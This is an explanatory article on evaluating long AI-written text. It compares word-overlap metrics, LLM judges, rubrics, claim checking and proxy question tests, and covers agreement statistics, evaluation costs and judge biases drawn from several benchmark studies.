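# Evaluating long AI-written text: when one LLM judgment is enough and when the evaluation must be split or replaced by a proxy test

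## Long text, its evaluators and how evaluators are tested

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write research reports, medical answers and stories as well as short replies. Developers and users need to know how good these texts are so they can choose between models, find faults or train the next model. A program can check the answer to a maths problem because there is usually only one right answer, but a report on housing policy has no single correct version, so somebody or something has to judge it. That evaluator can give one verdict on the whole text, split the verdict into smaller ones and combine them, or set a test whose result serves as a proxy for quality. Splitting usually costs more, and whether it gives a better verdict depends on the text and on how the verdict will be used.

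### What makes long text hard to score

Long text has no fixed minimum length. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at about 1,000 words for a piece of writing and 500 words for an answer to a question. The long outputs collected in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) average about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 7,000 English words. In the seven older collections that the paper lists for comparison, the average output has between 94 and 446 tokens. Much of what researchers know about automatic evaluators therefore comes from texts a page long or less.

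Besides its length, long text is hard to evaluate because an open question has many good answers, which may share little wording or even content. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) uses ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with an average of about 12 human answers per question. One of the questions is what causes traffic, which 12 people are unlikely to explain in the same way.

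A long text also has many qualities, and an overall mark depends on how much weight the reader gives to each. The text can be accurate but badly organised, or cover four subtopics thoroughly and omit the fifth. Some errors can be seen only by comparing distant passages, as when a figure on page 2 contradicts a figure on page 9. Chen and colleagues list organisation, consistency across sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics as the things an evaluator must assess in a long document but seldom has to assess in a short one.

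### Human raters and word-overlap metrics

Human judgment is the usual standard for evaluating text, but it is slow. Lin estimates in *ROUGE* that one large evaluation of summaries took more than 3,000 hours of human effort, for a few questions about language and content. Long answers are even harder for people to judge. When volunteers compared pairs of paragraph-length answers for Krishna and colleagues, they took about two minutes per pair, and many did not know the technical subjects well enough to tell whether an answer was correct.

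Automatic metrics avoid this labour. They are programs that compute a score by a fixed rule, most often by comparing the text with a reference, meaning a trusted answer that a person has written or checked. ROUGE, Lin's family of metrics for summaries, counts shared words. ROUGE-N takes the sequences of N words in the reference and gives the share of them that also occur in the candidate text. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

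R = LCS / m  
P = LCS / n  
ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

The score here gives equal weight to recall (R) and precision (P). Lin uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The candidate "police kill the gunman" has three of the four words in order, so R and P are both 3/4 and the score is 0.75. A paraphrase such as "officers shot the armed man dead" matches only "the", so R is 1/4, P is 1/6, and the score is 2 × (1/4 × 1/6) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 0.20. Lin also scores "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom. It has "the gunman" in the right order, so it scores 0.50, more than twice as high as the accurate paraphrase.

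For short summaries this weakness may be tolerable, because a summary tends to reuse the words of its source. Lin tested the metrics on summaries of about 10 to 400 words, and checked whether systems with high average ROUGE scores also had high average marks from people. Krishna and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L works badly on longer, freer answers, where it barely separated nonsense from good writing. They built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5, and compared its score with those of deliberately useless answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, copying the question five times got 20.0, and an answer to a different, randomly chosen question got 16.2. Two real systems from earlier work got 16.1 and 18.5. The longest human answer got 21.2, below the 24.4 of the researchers' own system, although people who compared those two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer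 14% of the time.

Researchers kept using ROUGE after that finding. Liu and colleagues report that 13 of 28 benchmarks for long-form writing use ROUGE or BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts in response to a prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the procedure to one step, in which the model receives the text along with a context containing instructions and perhaps some criteria, and outputs an evaluation. The evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two texts, or a selection from several options. Small changes in the prompt can change the result.

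The common set-ups go back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pointwise judging the model scores one text alone. In pairwise judging it reads two texts and picks the better or declares a tie. Pairs bring out small differences that separate scores can hide, but their number grows quickly: ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. Pointwise scores need only ten calls, though they may shift when the evaluator switches to another judge model. (Some researchers also use listwise judging, in which the model ranks several texts at once.)

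Either set-up can include a reference, which makes the judging reference-based. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt contained a reference solution. In some of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was judging misled it. A reference for a maths problem is only a few lines long, but open questions can require more. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) notes that an evaluator may need several references for an open question because the same information can take many forms, and that few or poor references make the evaluation poor.

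Two biases matter throughout. Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt, such as coming first. To counter it, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same text won both times, which doubles the number of calls. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer text when the extra length adds nothing. To provoke it, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword every item, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten with no new information. Swapping the order does not correct length bias. A flat penalty for length would be wrong, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete, and judge models differ in both the direction and the size of the bias.

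### One report, four evaluations

An invented example shows how much the method matters. The council of Harwick, a made-up town, asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and whether electric buses would cope with its hills in winter. The system replies:

> Harwick runs 40 diesel buses. A new electric bus costs £400,000 and a new diesel bus £250,000, but the electric one saves £15,000 a year in running costs, so it repays the difference in ten years. The depot's grid connection can already charge the whole fleet overnight. Neighbouring Eastmere replaced its entire fleet and has had fewer breakdowns since. Electric buses also emit no exhaust. The council should order 40 electric buses now and begin the grid connection upgrade they require.

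Most of this matches the council's own records, which serve as the reference. But according to those records, the depot can charge only 15 buses, and Eastmere replaced half of its fleet. The reply also contradicts itself about the grid connection and leaves out winter.

Suppose first that an LLM judge gives the whole text a single score, called a holistic judgment, of 7 out of 10. The score may be a fair impression of a clear, well-argued reply, but the council can't tell from it what is wrong, and another evaluator could give the same score for other reasons.

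Next, the judge applies five criteria, each a requirement that the text can meet or fail:

1. It recommends for or against replacing the fleet.
2. It covers performance on hills in winter.
3. It compares costs with figures.
4. It contains no contradictions.
5. It names a next step for the council.

A set of criteria like this is a rubric, and a rubric made of yes-or-no questions is a checklist. The reply fails the second and fourth items, so it gets 3 out of 5. If the council cares most about winter and gives that item a weight of 3, the score falls to 3 out of 7, or 0.43, even though no verdict changes. The error about Eastmere goes unnoticed because none of the five items involves the council's records.

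The third method splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable fact. The reply has ten, from "Harwick runs 40 diesel buses" to "the buses require an upgrade of the grid connection". The recommendation is advice, so it does not count. Eight of the ten claims match the records, which gives the reply a precision, or share of content that is correct, of 0.8. This check reveals both false claims but not the missing answer about winter, because the list contains only what the writer chose to include. To measure completeness, the share of the required content that the text includes, an evaluator needs a list of that content made independently of the text.

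Set questions supply such a list. The evaluator writes five questions with an answer key, and a model has to answer them from the reply alone. The model correctly answers how much more an electric bus costs and how soon it repays the difference. But the reply gives contradictory answers on how many buses the depot can charge today, a wrong answer on how much of its fleet Eastmere replaced, and no answer on how far an electric bus can run on a winter day, so it scores 2 out of 5. This is a proxy test because the score measures how well the text informs a reader, which the evaluator takes as a sign of quality. Ito and colleagues describe a related method for summaries, in which a program answers the same questions from the source and from the summary and compares the answers. They note that it depends on good questions, and that methods that check content in this way are hard to apply to verbosity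 or incoherence.

The same 85 words have now earned 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. None of these is a mistake, because each figure measures something different.

The rubric splits the criteria, so each judgment covers one quality of the whole text, while the claim list splits the text, so each judgment covers whether one small piece is true. The difference matters when sentences that are far apart contradict each other. A judge that reads the whole reply for contradictions can find the two conflicting sentences about the grid connection, but a judge that sees one claim at a time cannot. It caught the false one here only because the council's records happened to cover the depot. Evaluators can also split both the criteria and the text, applying each criterion to each section. Splitting may reduce error by making each judgment simpler, but that has to be tested.

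### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers give it texts that people have already rated and measure how often the two agree. Five measures recur.

- Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge gives the same answer as the human label.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond chance, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance.
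- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement; it allows any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings: the number of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs (a variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties).
- Macro-F1 computes an F1 score for each label, which balances false alarms against misses, and averages the labels equally, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

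For numerical scores, researchers also report correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with their ranks.

Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate an LLM judge, as a worked example shows. An expert and an LLM judge each mark 100 reports as acceptable or not. Both accept 70 and both reject 10. The judge accepts 12 that the expert rejects, and rejects 8 that the expert accepts. They agree on 80 reports, so accuracy is 0.80. But the judge accepts 82% of all reports and the expert 78%. Two raters who accepted reports at random at those rates would both accept 0.82 × 0.78 = 64.0% of them and both reject 0.18 × 0.22 = 4.0%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is modest. Macro-F1 is 0.69, the average of the F1 scores for "acceptable" (0.88)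 and "not acceptable" (0.50). A judge that accepted every report would have an accuracy of 0.78 and a kappa of zero.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had LLM judges choose between two short answers or call a tie. The best set-up agreed with people on 71.0% of 400 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.549. Its accuracy is lower than in the invented case but its kappa is much higher, because the three options were used fairly evenly and chance accounts for only about 36% agreement. Accuracy figures from different tasks are not comparable unless the reader knows what accuracy guessing would produce on each.

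A judge's agreement with experts can be measured on single texts (item-level agreement) or on the ranking of the systems that wrote them, after averaging over many texts (system-level agreement). Suppose three systems write 100 reports each, and experts give them average marks of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0. A judge whose averages are 7.1, 7.3 and 7.8 has ranked the systems perfectly, even if its marks on individual reports are often two points out, because errors in both directions cancel. That judge is good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding whether a particular report can go to the council. Errors cancel only when they are unrelated to which system wrote the report. If the judge marks reports higher for being longer, and one system writes longer reports, averaging over more texts does not reduce the bias.

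Finally, human raters disagree with each other. How often they agree is called the human ceiling, and a judge's result means little without it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chat answers, the same rate at which people agreed with one another, so there was little left to gain on that task by this measure. The same 80% would be a poor result where experts agree 95% of the time. A judge can also be more accurate than the raters, but finding an error they all missed lowers its agreement with them.

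### What an evaluation costs

A simple formula covers most cases:

cost per report = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + (human hours × hourly pay) / reports that share the criteria

When the calls differ in size, one adds up their costs separately. *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices of September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from Anthropic, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

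If the Harwick report is a full-length one of 9,000 tokens, the instructions add 1,000, and the judge writes 500 tokens per verdict, one score from Opus 5.5 costs 10,000 × $4/million + 500 × $20/million = $0.05. Scoring five criteria in separate calls costs $0.25. A report of this length might contain 200 claims. Extracting them takes one call with 5,000 tokens of output, which costs $0.14. Checking each claim against 2,000 tokens of records, with a 100-token verdict, costs $0.01, so extracting and checking all 200 costs $2.14. Answering twenty set questions takes one call (1,000 tokens of output) and marking the answers takes another (3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output). Together these two calls cost about $0.08.

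For the cost of human labor, I assume that an expert paid $60 an hour needs two hours to write the criteria and four to write the questions and their answer key, and that the records for checking claims are already available.

| Method | Model cost per report | Human hours | Total per report, 10 reports on the question | Total per report, 1,000 reports on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | $0.05 | 0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
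| Five criteria, one call each | $0.25 | 2 | $12.25 | $0.37 |
| 200 claims | $2.14 | 0 | $2.14 | $2.14 |
| 20 set questions | $0.08 | 4 | $24.08 | $0.32 |

For a handful of reports, the expert's time costs far more than everything else. For a thousand, as when a developer tests each new version of a system on the same question, claim checking becomes the most expensive method. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert annotation of 640 long reports, or $3.53 each.

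Methods that use many calls can be made cheaper in two ways. The first is to reuse input, since Anthropic charges less for input that the model has just processed. Storing the input costs $5 per million tokens, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, and Anthropic lists a price of $0.20 per million for each reuse. If the five criterion calls share one stored copy of the report, their cost drops from $0.25 to about $0.12. The second is to use a cheaper model. Luna's prices are a fortieth of Opus 5.5's, so at the same token counts, extracting and checking all 200 claims would cost about five cents, as much as a single overall score from the stronger model.

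## Human raters on long answers and summaries

Researchers test automatic evaluators by comparing them with human raters, so the results depend on who the raters are, what question they answer and how often they agree. Papers often leave these details out. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, analysed papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and found that only about half of those using human raters for long text published the raters' guidelines. They also found that the share of papers on long-form generation using human raters fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

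### Experts choosing between long answers

The simplest question for a rater is which of two answers is better. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) asked this of 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law. The questions came from Reddit, and each pair contained either two human answers or a human answer and one from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The experts chose an answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

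Two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts weighing qualities differently. One expert may prefer the more complete answer and another the clearer one without either being mistaken.

They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowdworkers, while the crowdworkers more often went by how concise or specific an answer was. For both groups, ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part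 of the gap, but it makes sense that expertise matters too. One expert rejected an answer for claiming that blood thinners break up clots, an error most lay readers would miss.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful and that evaluators should rate qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. Their data only partly support this. Agreement of 80% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the experts never rated the qualities separately, so nobody knows whether separate ratings would have increased agreement.

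### How closely metrics and LLM judges match people

Among automatic metrics, ROUGE agreed with 58% of the same experts' choices, and a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences agreed with 69%. Always picking the longer answer matched 68% of the choices, but only 48% to 61% on four other sets of comparisons. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) later tested six LLM judges on the experts' comparisons. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, agreed with 74% of the choices, and GPT-5 with 69%, about the same as picking the longer answer.

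*LFQA-E* is a larger and harder test, with 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions from Reddit and Chinese exam papers. The researchers deliberately paired answers of similar quality. Each question has an expert-checked reference. Raters picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and then chose the more complete and informative answer or called a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and its two raters agreed with a kappa of about 0.65. Three other people, all with doctorates, then repeated the comparisons to measure how well a person matches the resulting labels.

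| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Picking the longer answer | 47.7% |
| FineSurE with GPT-4o | 45.4% |

Ties explain some of the gap between people and models. The LLM judges that Fan and colleagues checked for ties recognised fewer than 15% of them. With ties removed, GPT-4o rose from 57.5% to 63.9%, but a large gap remained. FineSurE, which splits the evaluation to check facts, scored 12 points lower than the same model making one overall choice, so splitting does not guarantee a closer match with people. GPT-4o cost about 0.6 cents per English comparison, while human raters earned about 40 cents per comparison ($2 for four to six). None of these models is newer than GPT-5, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may do better.

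Results were similar on *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large set of human preferences between long answers. Three LLM judges agreed with people 68% to 69% of the time, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reached 68%. Giving one of the judges a rubric changed its accuracy from 69.3% to 68.5%.

Judges can also score answers one at a time. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), people rated the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 answers by seven language models. The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely automatic scores followed those ratings. The LLM judge was a model from the GPT-4 family, given either a basic prompt or one with more detailed scoring instructions.

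| Questions | ROUGE-L | LLM judge, basic prompt | LLM judge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Open questions from Yahoo users (ANTIQUE) | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Factual questions from Wikipedia (WikiEval) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The best evaluator depends on the questions. Word overlap was useless on the open questions but slightly better than the LLM judge on WikiEval, where the answers are more fixed. The detailed prompt helped a lot on one collection and hardly mattered on the other two. The 0.83 on ANTIQUE overstates how well the judge can grade a single answer. When each model's answers were analyzed separately, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.75, so some of the 0.83 comes from telling strong models from weak ones.

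Xian and colleagues also found that LLM judges were less likely than people to give long answers low scores, and that they favoured their own answers. Gemini 2.0 won 47% of its comparisons with GPT-4o when Gemini was the judge, but only 26% when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 was.

### Items on which raters disagree

An average over a whole collection mixes clear cases with contested ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single correlation can hide a judge's errors, and grouped items by how much the human raters agreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to three collections of software texts: 1,163 summaries of code, 400 commit messages (notes in which programmers describe a change) and 124 pieces of code rated for readability. These texts are short, but the same statistical problems can arise with text of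 any length.

Most studies combine the human ratings of an item into one label, usually the median or mean, and treat it as the right answer. This can understate or overstate how well a judge agrees with the raters. If five raters give a text 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, the median is 2, and a judge that gives it 5 is three points off despite agreeing with two of the five. If three raters give 1, 3 and 5, a judge that always gives a safe 3 matches the label perfectly, although no two raters agree.

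A judge is especially likely to look better than it is when researchers compare its agreement with the pooled label to the raters' agreement with one another. The pooled label smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than another person's rating. On readability, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, while the raters had 0.23 among themselves, so the model looks better than a person. To make the comparison fairer, He et al. held out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. The human figure rose to 0.40, above the model's, though with so few items the difference is not statistically significant.

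The choice of items can also make a judge look better than it is. Contested items are those on which the raters disagree, so human agreement on them is low by definition, while the judge's score plays no part in selecting them. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label, and the held-out humans had about zero. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to determine which summaries were contested. This rater led the others by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. A lead on contested items is therefore not evidence that a model judges better than people.

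For a single figure that avoids pooled labels, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement (HCA):

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

For each item, D is the average distance between the judge's score and the individual human ratings, C is the average distance between the human raters, and R is the distance expected from a random scorer. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, so an item rated 1, 3 and 5 would normally get no weight. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than a random scorer, and a score of 1 means it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. Claude Opus 4.8 got 0.79 for judging how well commit messages describe a change and 0.76 for how well they explain the reason for it.

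Across all items, the best judge from each original study fell below the held-out humans in all nine comparisons. The newer models Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Even on code summaries that all three raters scored identically for content, these models reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 with the human score, so disagreement among the raters cannot explain those misses.

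The human baseline in *LFQA-E* is fair by this standard, because the people with doctorates and the LLM judges were scored against the same labels. Pooling therefore does not explain GPT-5's 17-point deficit on long answers. It is unknown how much of that deficit comes from contested comparisons.

### Splitting the judgment for human raters

If disagreement makes the human standard less reliable, one remedy is to ask raters smaller questions. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that few had tried this. Only 44 had people rate the summaries at all. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of those and judged smaller pieces in six.

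Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of rating faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what a summary says. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each about 200 words long. In one condition, three raters gave each summary a single score. In the other, three raters marked every clause or similar unit as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported units. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 with single scores to 6.8 with unit-by-unit marking for the stories. For two sets of biomedical summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3 and from 11.7 to 9.3.

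There are two likely reasons. Raters can disagree about what a rating of 70 out of 100 means, but not about what 70% of units supported means. Small errors also cancel out, so if a summary has 20 units and each rater independently misjudges 10% of them, the raters' scores will have a standard deviation of only about 6.7 points. Some of the improvement could also come from the raters, since different people did the two tasks.

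Splitting did not change how the human summaries and those of two models ranked, either for the stories or for the second biomedical set. A developer who only wants to know which of a few models is most faithful might therefore not need unit ratings. But on the biomedical summaries, unit ratings reduced the average uncertainty in the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics from 0.35 to 0.15.

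Rating every unit is slow, so the researchers also tested random samples. Scores from half the units ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%, but on average it would still be lower than for whole-summary ratings. With 30% of the units or fewer, the biomedical ratings varied more than the whole-summary ones. A sample can also miss errors when a summary has only one or two.

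Judging half as many units probably saves less than half the time, because raters have to learn the source first. In a separate test, raters took a median of 116 seconds per unit for the first five units of a summary and 41 seconds per unit overall. Highlighting relevant passages sped up the first few units but did not save time overall or improve accuracy.

The choice of raters also matters, even when the task is split into units. In a screening test with planted errors, crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk classified 62% of the units correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience classified 90% correctly.

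*LongEval* covers only faithfulness. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested other qualities with six physicians, who often disagree about what makes a good answer. The physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or one sentence at a time, with up to six sentences per answer. The answers were short, averaging 106 to 170 tokens depending on the writer.

| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement with sentence ratings |
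|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of handling the sentence ratings. Agreement is measured with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement by the number of options alone. It runs high when nearly every sentence gets the same label, so agreement on correctness may have risen partly because most sentences are correct. The fall in agreement on relevance is harder to attribute to the measure. A sentence's relevance depends on the sentences around it, and a missing warning does not belong to any sentence. In the reply to Harwick council, raters would probably agree that the sentence about Eastmere is false but might well disagree on whether the remark about exhaust is relevant.

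The physicians spent an average of 460 seconds per answer rating individual sentences, compared with 239 giving a single overall rating. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results (a correlation above 0.8) at about half the cost. So for human raters, splitting is worth the effort when judging whether statements are true or supported, and rating a sample of them may be enough. Relevance is better judged on the whole answer. Both studies measured whether splitting makes raters agree more. This does not prove that it makes them more accurate, since raters can agree on a mistake.

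## One LLM judgment of a whole document

The cheapest way to evaluate a long document is to ask an LLM judge for one verdict on the whole document. Most of the judges in the previous section read answers of a page or less, so their results may not hold for a 20-page report. To test this, Chen and colleagues turned the long outputs mentioned earlier into LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks that combines six human-labeled datasets.

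| Dataset | Texts | Average tokens | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 Chinese research reports by AI systems | 18,013 | Three experts' scores out of 100 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 Chinese and English reports, with tables and figures | 10,131 | Two annotators' scores out of 10 |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science research, four per topic | 28,758 | Two experts' rankings, for structure and for content |
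| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | Preferences shared by at least two of three raters |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to questions | 3,053 | Whether the final answer is correct |
| MA | 90 comparisons of medical reviews | 4,764 | Eight annotators' preferences for insight |

The researchers tested eight judge configurations: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-32B (with and without step-by-step reasoning), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They tested each with a plain instruction, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference. Accuracy averaged 0.564 across the 32 combinations. Qwen3-Max with a reference was the most accurate, at 0.674, and only 12 combinations exceeded 0.60.

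### What an accuracy of 0.56 means

Chen and colleagues describe 0.564 as only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but that baseline is rough. On every dataset except VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the human raters. If the judge scored the texts one at a time, the researchers compared its scores afterwards. A tie counts as correct only if the raters also tied. Suppose a judge that scores at random gives equal scores to a share t of the pairs, and the raters do so for a share h. The judge's expected accuracy is then:

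(1 − t)(1 − h) / 2 + th

If the raters never tie and the judge ties on 30% of pairs, guessing on the other 70% gives an expected agreement of 0.35. A judge that gives every report an 8 ties on every pair, so its agreement is zero.

GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that this matters in practice. With the plain prompt, its rankings of the surveys by content had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.02), but its accuracy was 0.28, far below 0.5. Ties and failed calls probably account for most of the shortfall. The researchers counted an error when a prompt exceeded a model's length limit or a model refused to judge a text for safety reasons.

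LLM judges often give long reports the same score when they score each one separately. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of research reports of similar length and quality. Scores clustered at 80 and 85 out of 100, and a tie counted as an error. Qwen3-235B identified the better report in 81% of pairs when it saw both at once, but in 52.5% when it scored each alone. Across the models tested, direct comparison was about 25 percentage points more accurate. Other LLMs produced the labels using detailed rubrics, and PhD holders and PhD students removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. The 81% therefore mostly measures agreement with other LLMs, but the gap between the two methods is large enough to matter.

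To find out which of two reports is better, an evaluator should therefore show the judge both at once. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, comparing two 9,000-token reports costs about $0.09, or $0.17 if the comparison is repeated with the order swapped. Scoring them separately costs $0.10.

Human disagreement also limits judge accuracy more on some datasets than on others. On DeepResearch Bench, the experts agreed with one another 68% of the time, and judges with a rubric reached an average accuracy of 70.8%. This suggests there is limited room for improvement, although the comparison favors the judges because they were measured against the experts' average score. On RealDeepResearch, human disagreement is a weaker explanation for the judges' errors. The annotators' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but the judges' accuracy was between 42% and 48%.

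### When rubrics and references help

Averaging the eight judges' published results for each dataset shows that the value of each aid depends on the task.

| Dataset | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 | 0.466 |
| SurGE, structure | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| SurGE, content | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
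| Medical reviews (MA) | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Creative writing | 0.577 | 0.578 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 | 0.784 |

Without VerifyBench, rubrics help more than references, averaging 0.555 against 0.541, and the plain prompt averages 0.522. Including VerifyBench puts references first, with an average of 0.587 across the datasets that have them, compared with 0.554 for rubrics and 0.579 for both together. In VerifyBench, the reference is the correct answer, so the judge only has to check whether two answers match.

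Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where the experts had scored reports on four stated qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions and readability. They lowered average accuracy by 9 points on survey content and 4 points on medical reviews. A rubric describes what the experts were looking for but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise a real insight in a medical review, which may be why rubrics didn't help there.

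Giving Qwen3-Max a rubric as well as a reference lowered its accuracy in judging survey structure from 0.82 to 0.50. The extra material pushed some prompts past the models' limits, which may explain some of the drop.

Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.576 without it and 0.525 with it. Given a rubric, Qwen3-32B without reasoning also had the highest rank correlation with the human scores on the reports and surveys (0.565), although several other judges had higher accuracy. So the best judge for choosing between two texts may not be the best for ranking a whole set.

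### The effects of length and order

Chen and colleagues tested whether longer texts are harder to judge by splitting each dataset into quarters by length and comparing the accuracy of four strong judges across the quarters, using the plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second quarter, on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts, and on medical reviews there was no clear pattern.

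Even the decline on SurGE may have little to do with length. One of the four surveys on each topic comes from a basic system whose surveys average 2,156 tokens, while the other three sources average 23,000 to 47,000. Most of the shorter pairs therefore include the basic system's survey, which is probably the easiest to rank.

Evaluation software can cut off a long document before the judge reads it. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-written reports on humanitarian crises with professional ones, but its software cut off each report after 20,000 characters, and 56 of the 100 professional reports were longer than that. When 12 of these were judged again in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the AI reports' apparent lead over the professional ones.

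Position bias is a larger problem. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of creative texts or medical reviews in both orders, and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different text. Choosing at random would produce this result for half the pairs. On creative writing, the rate was 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6, 46.0% for GPT-5.2, 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

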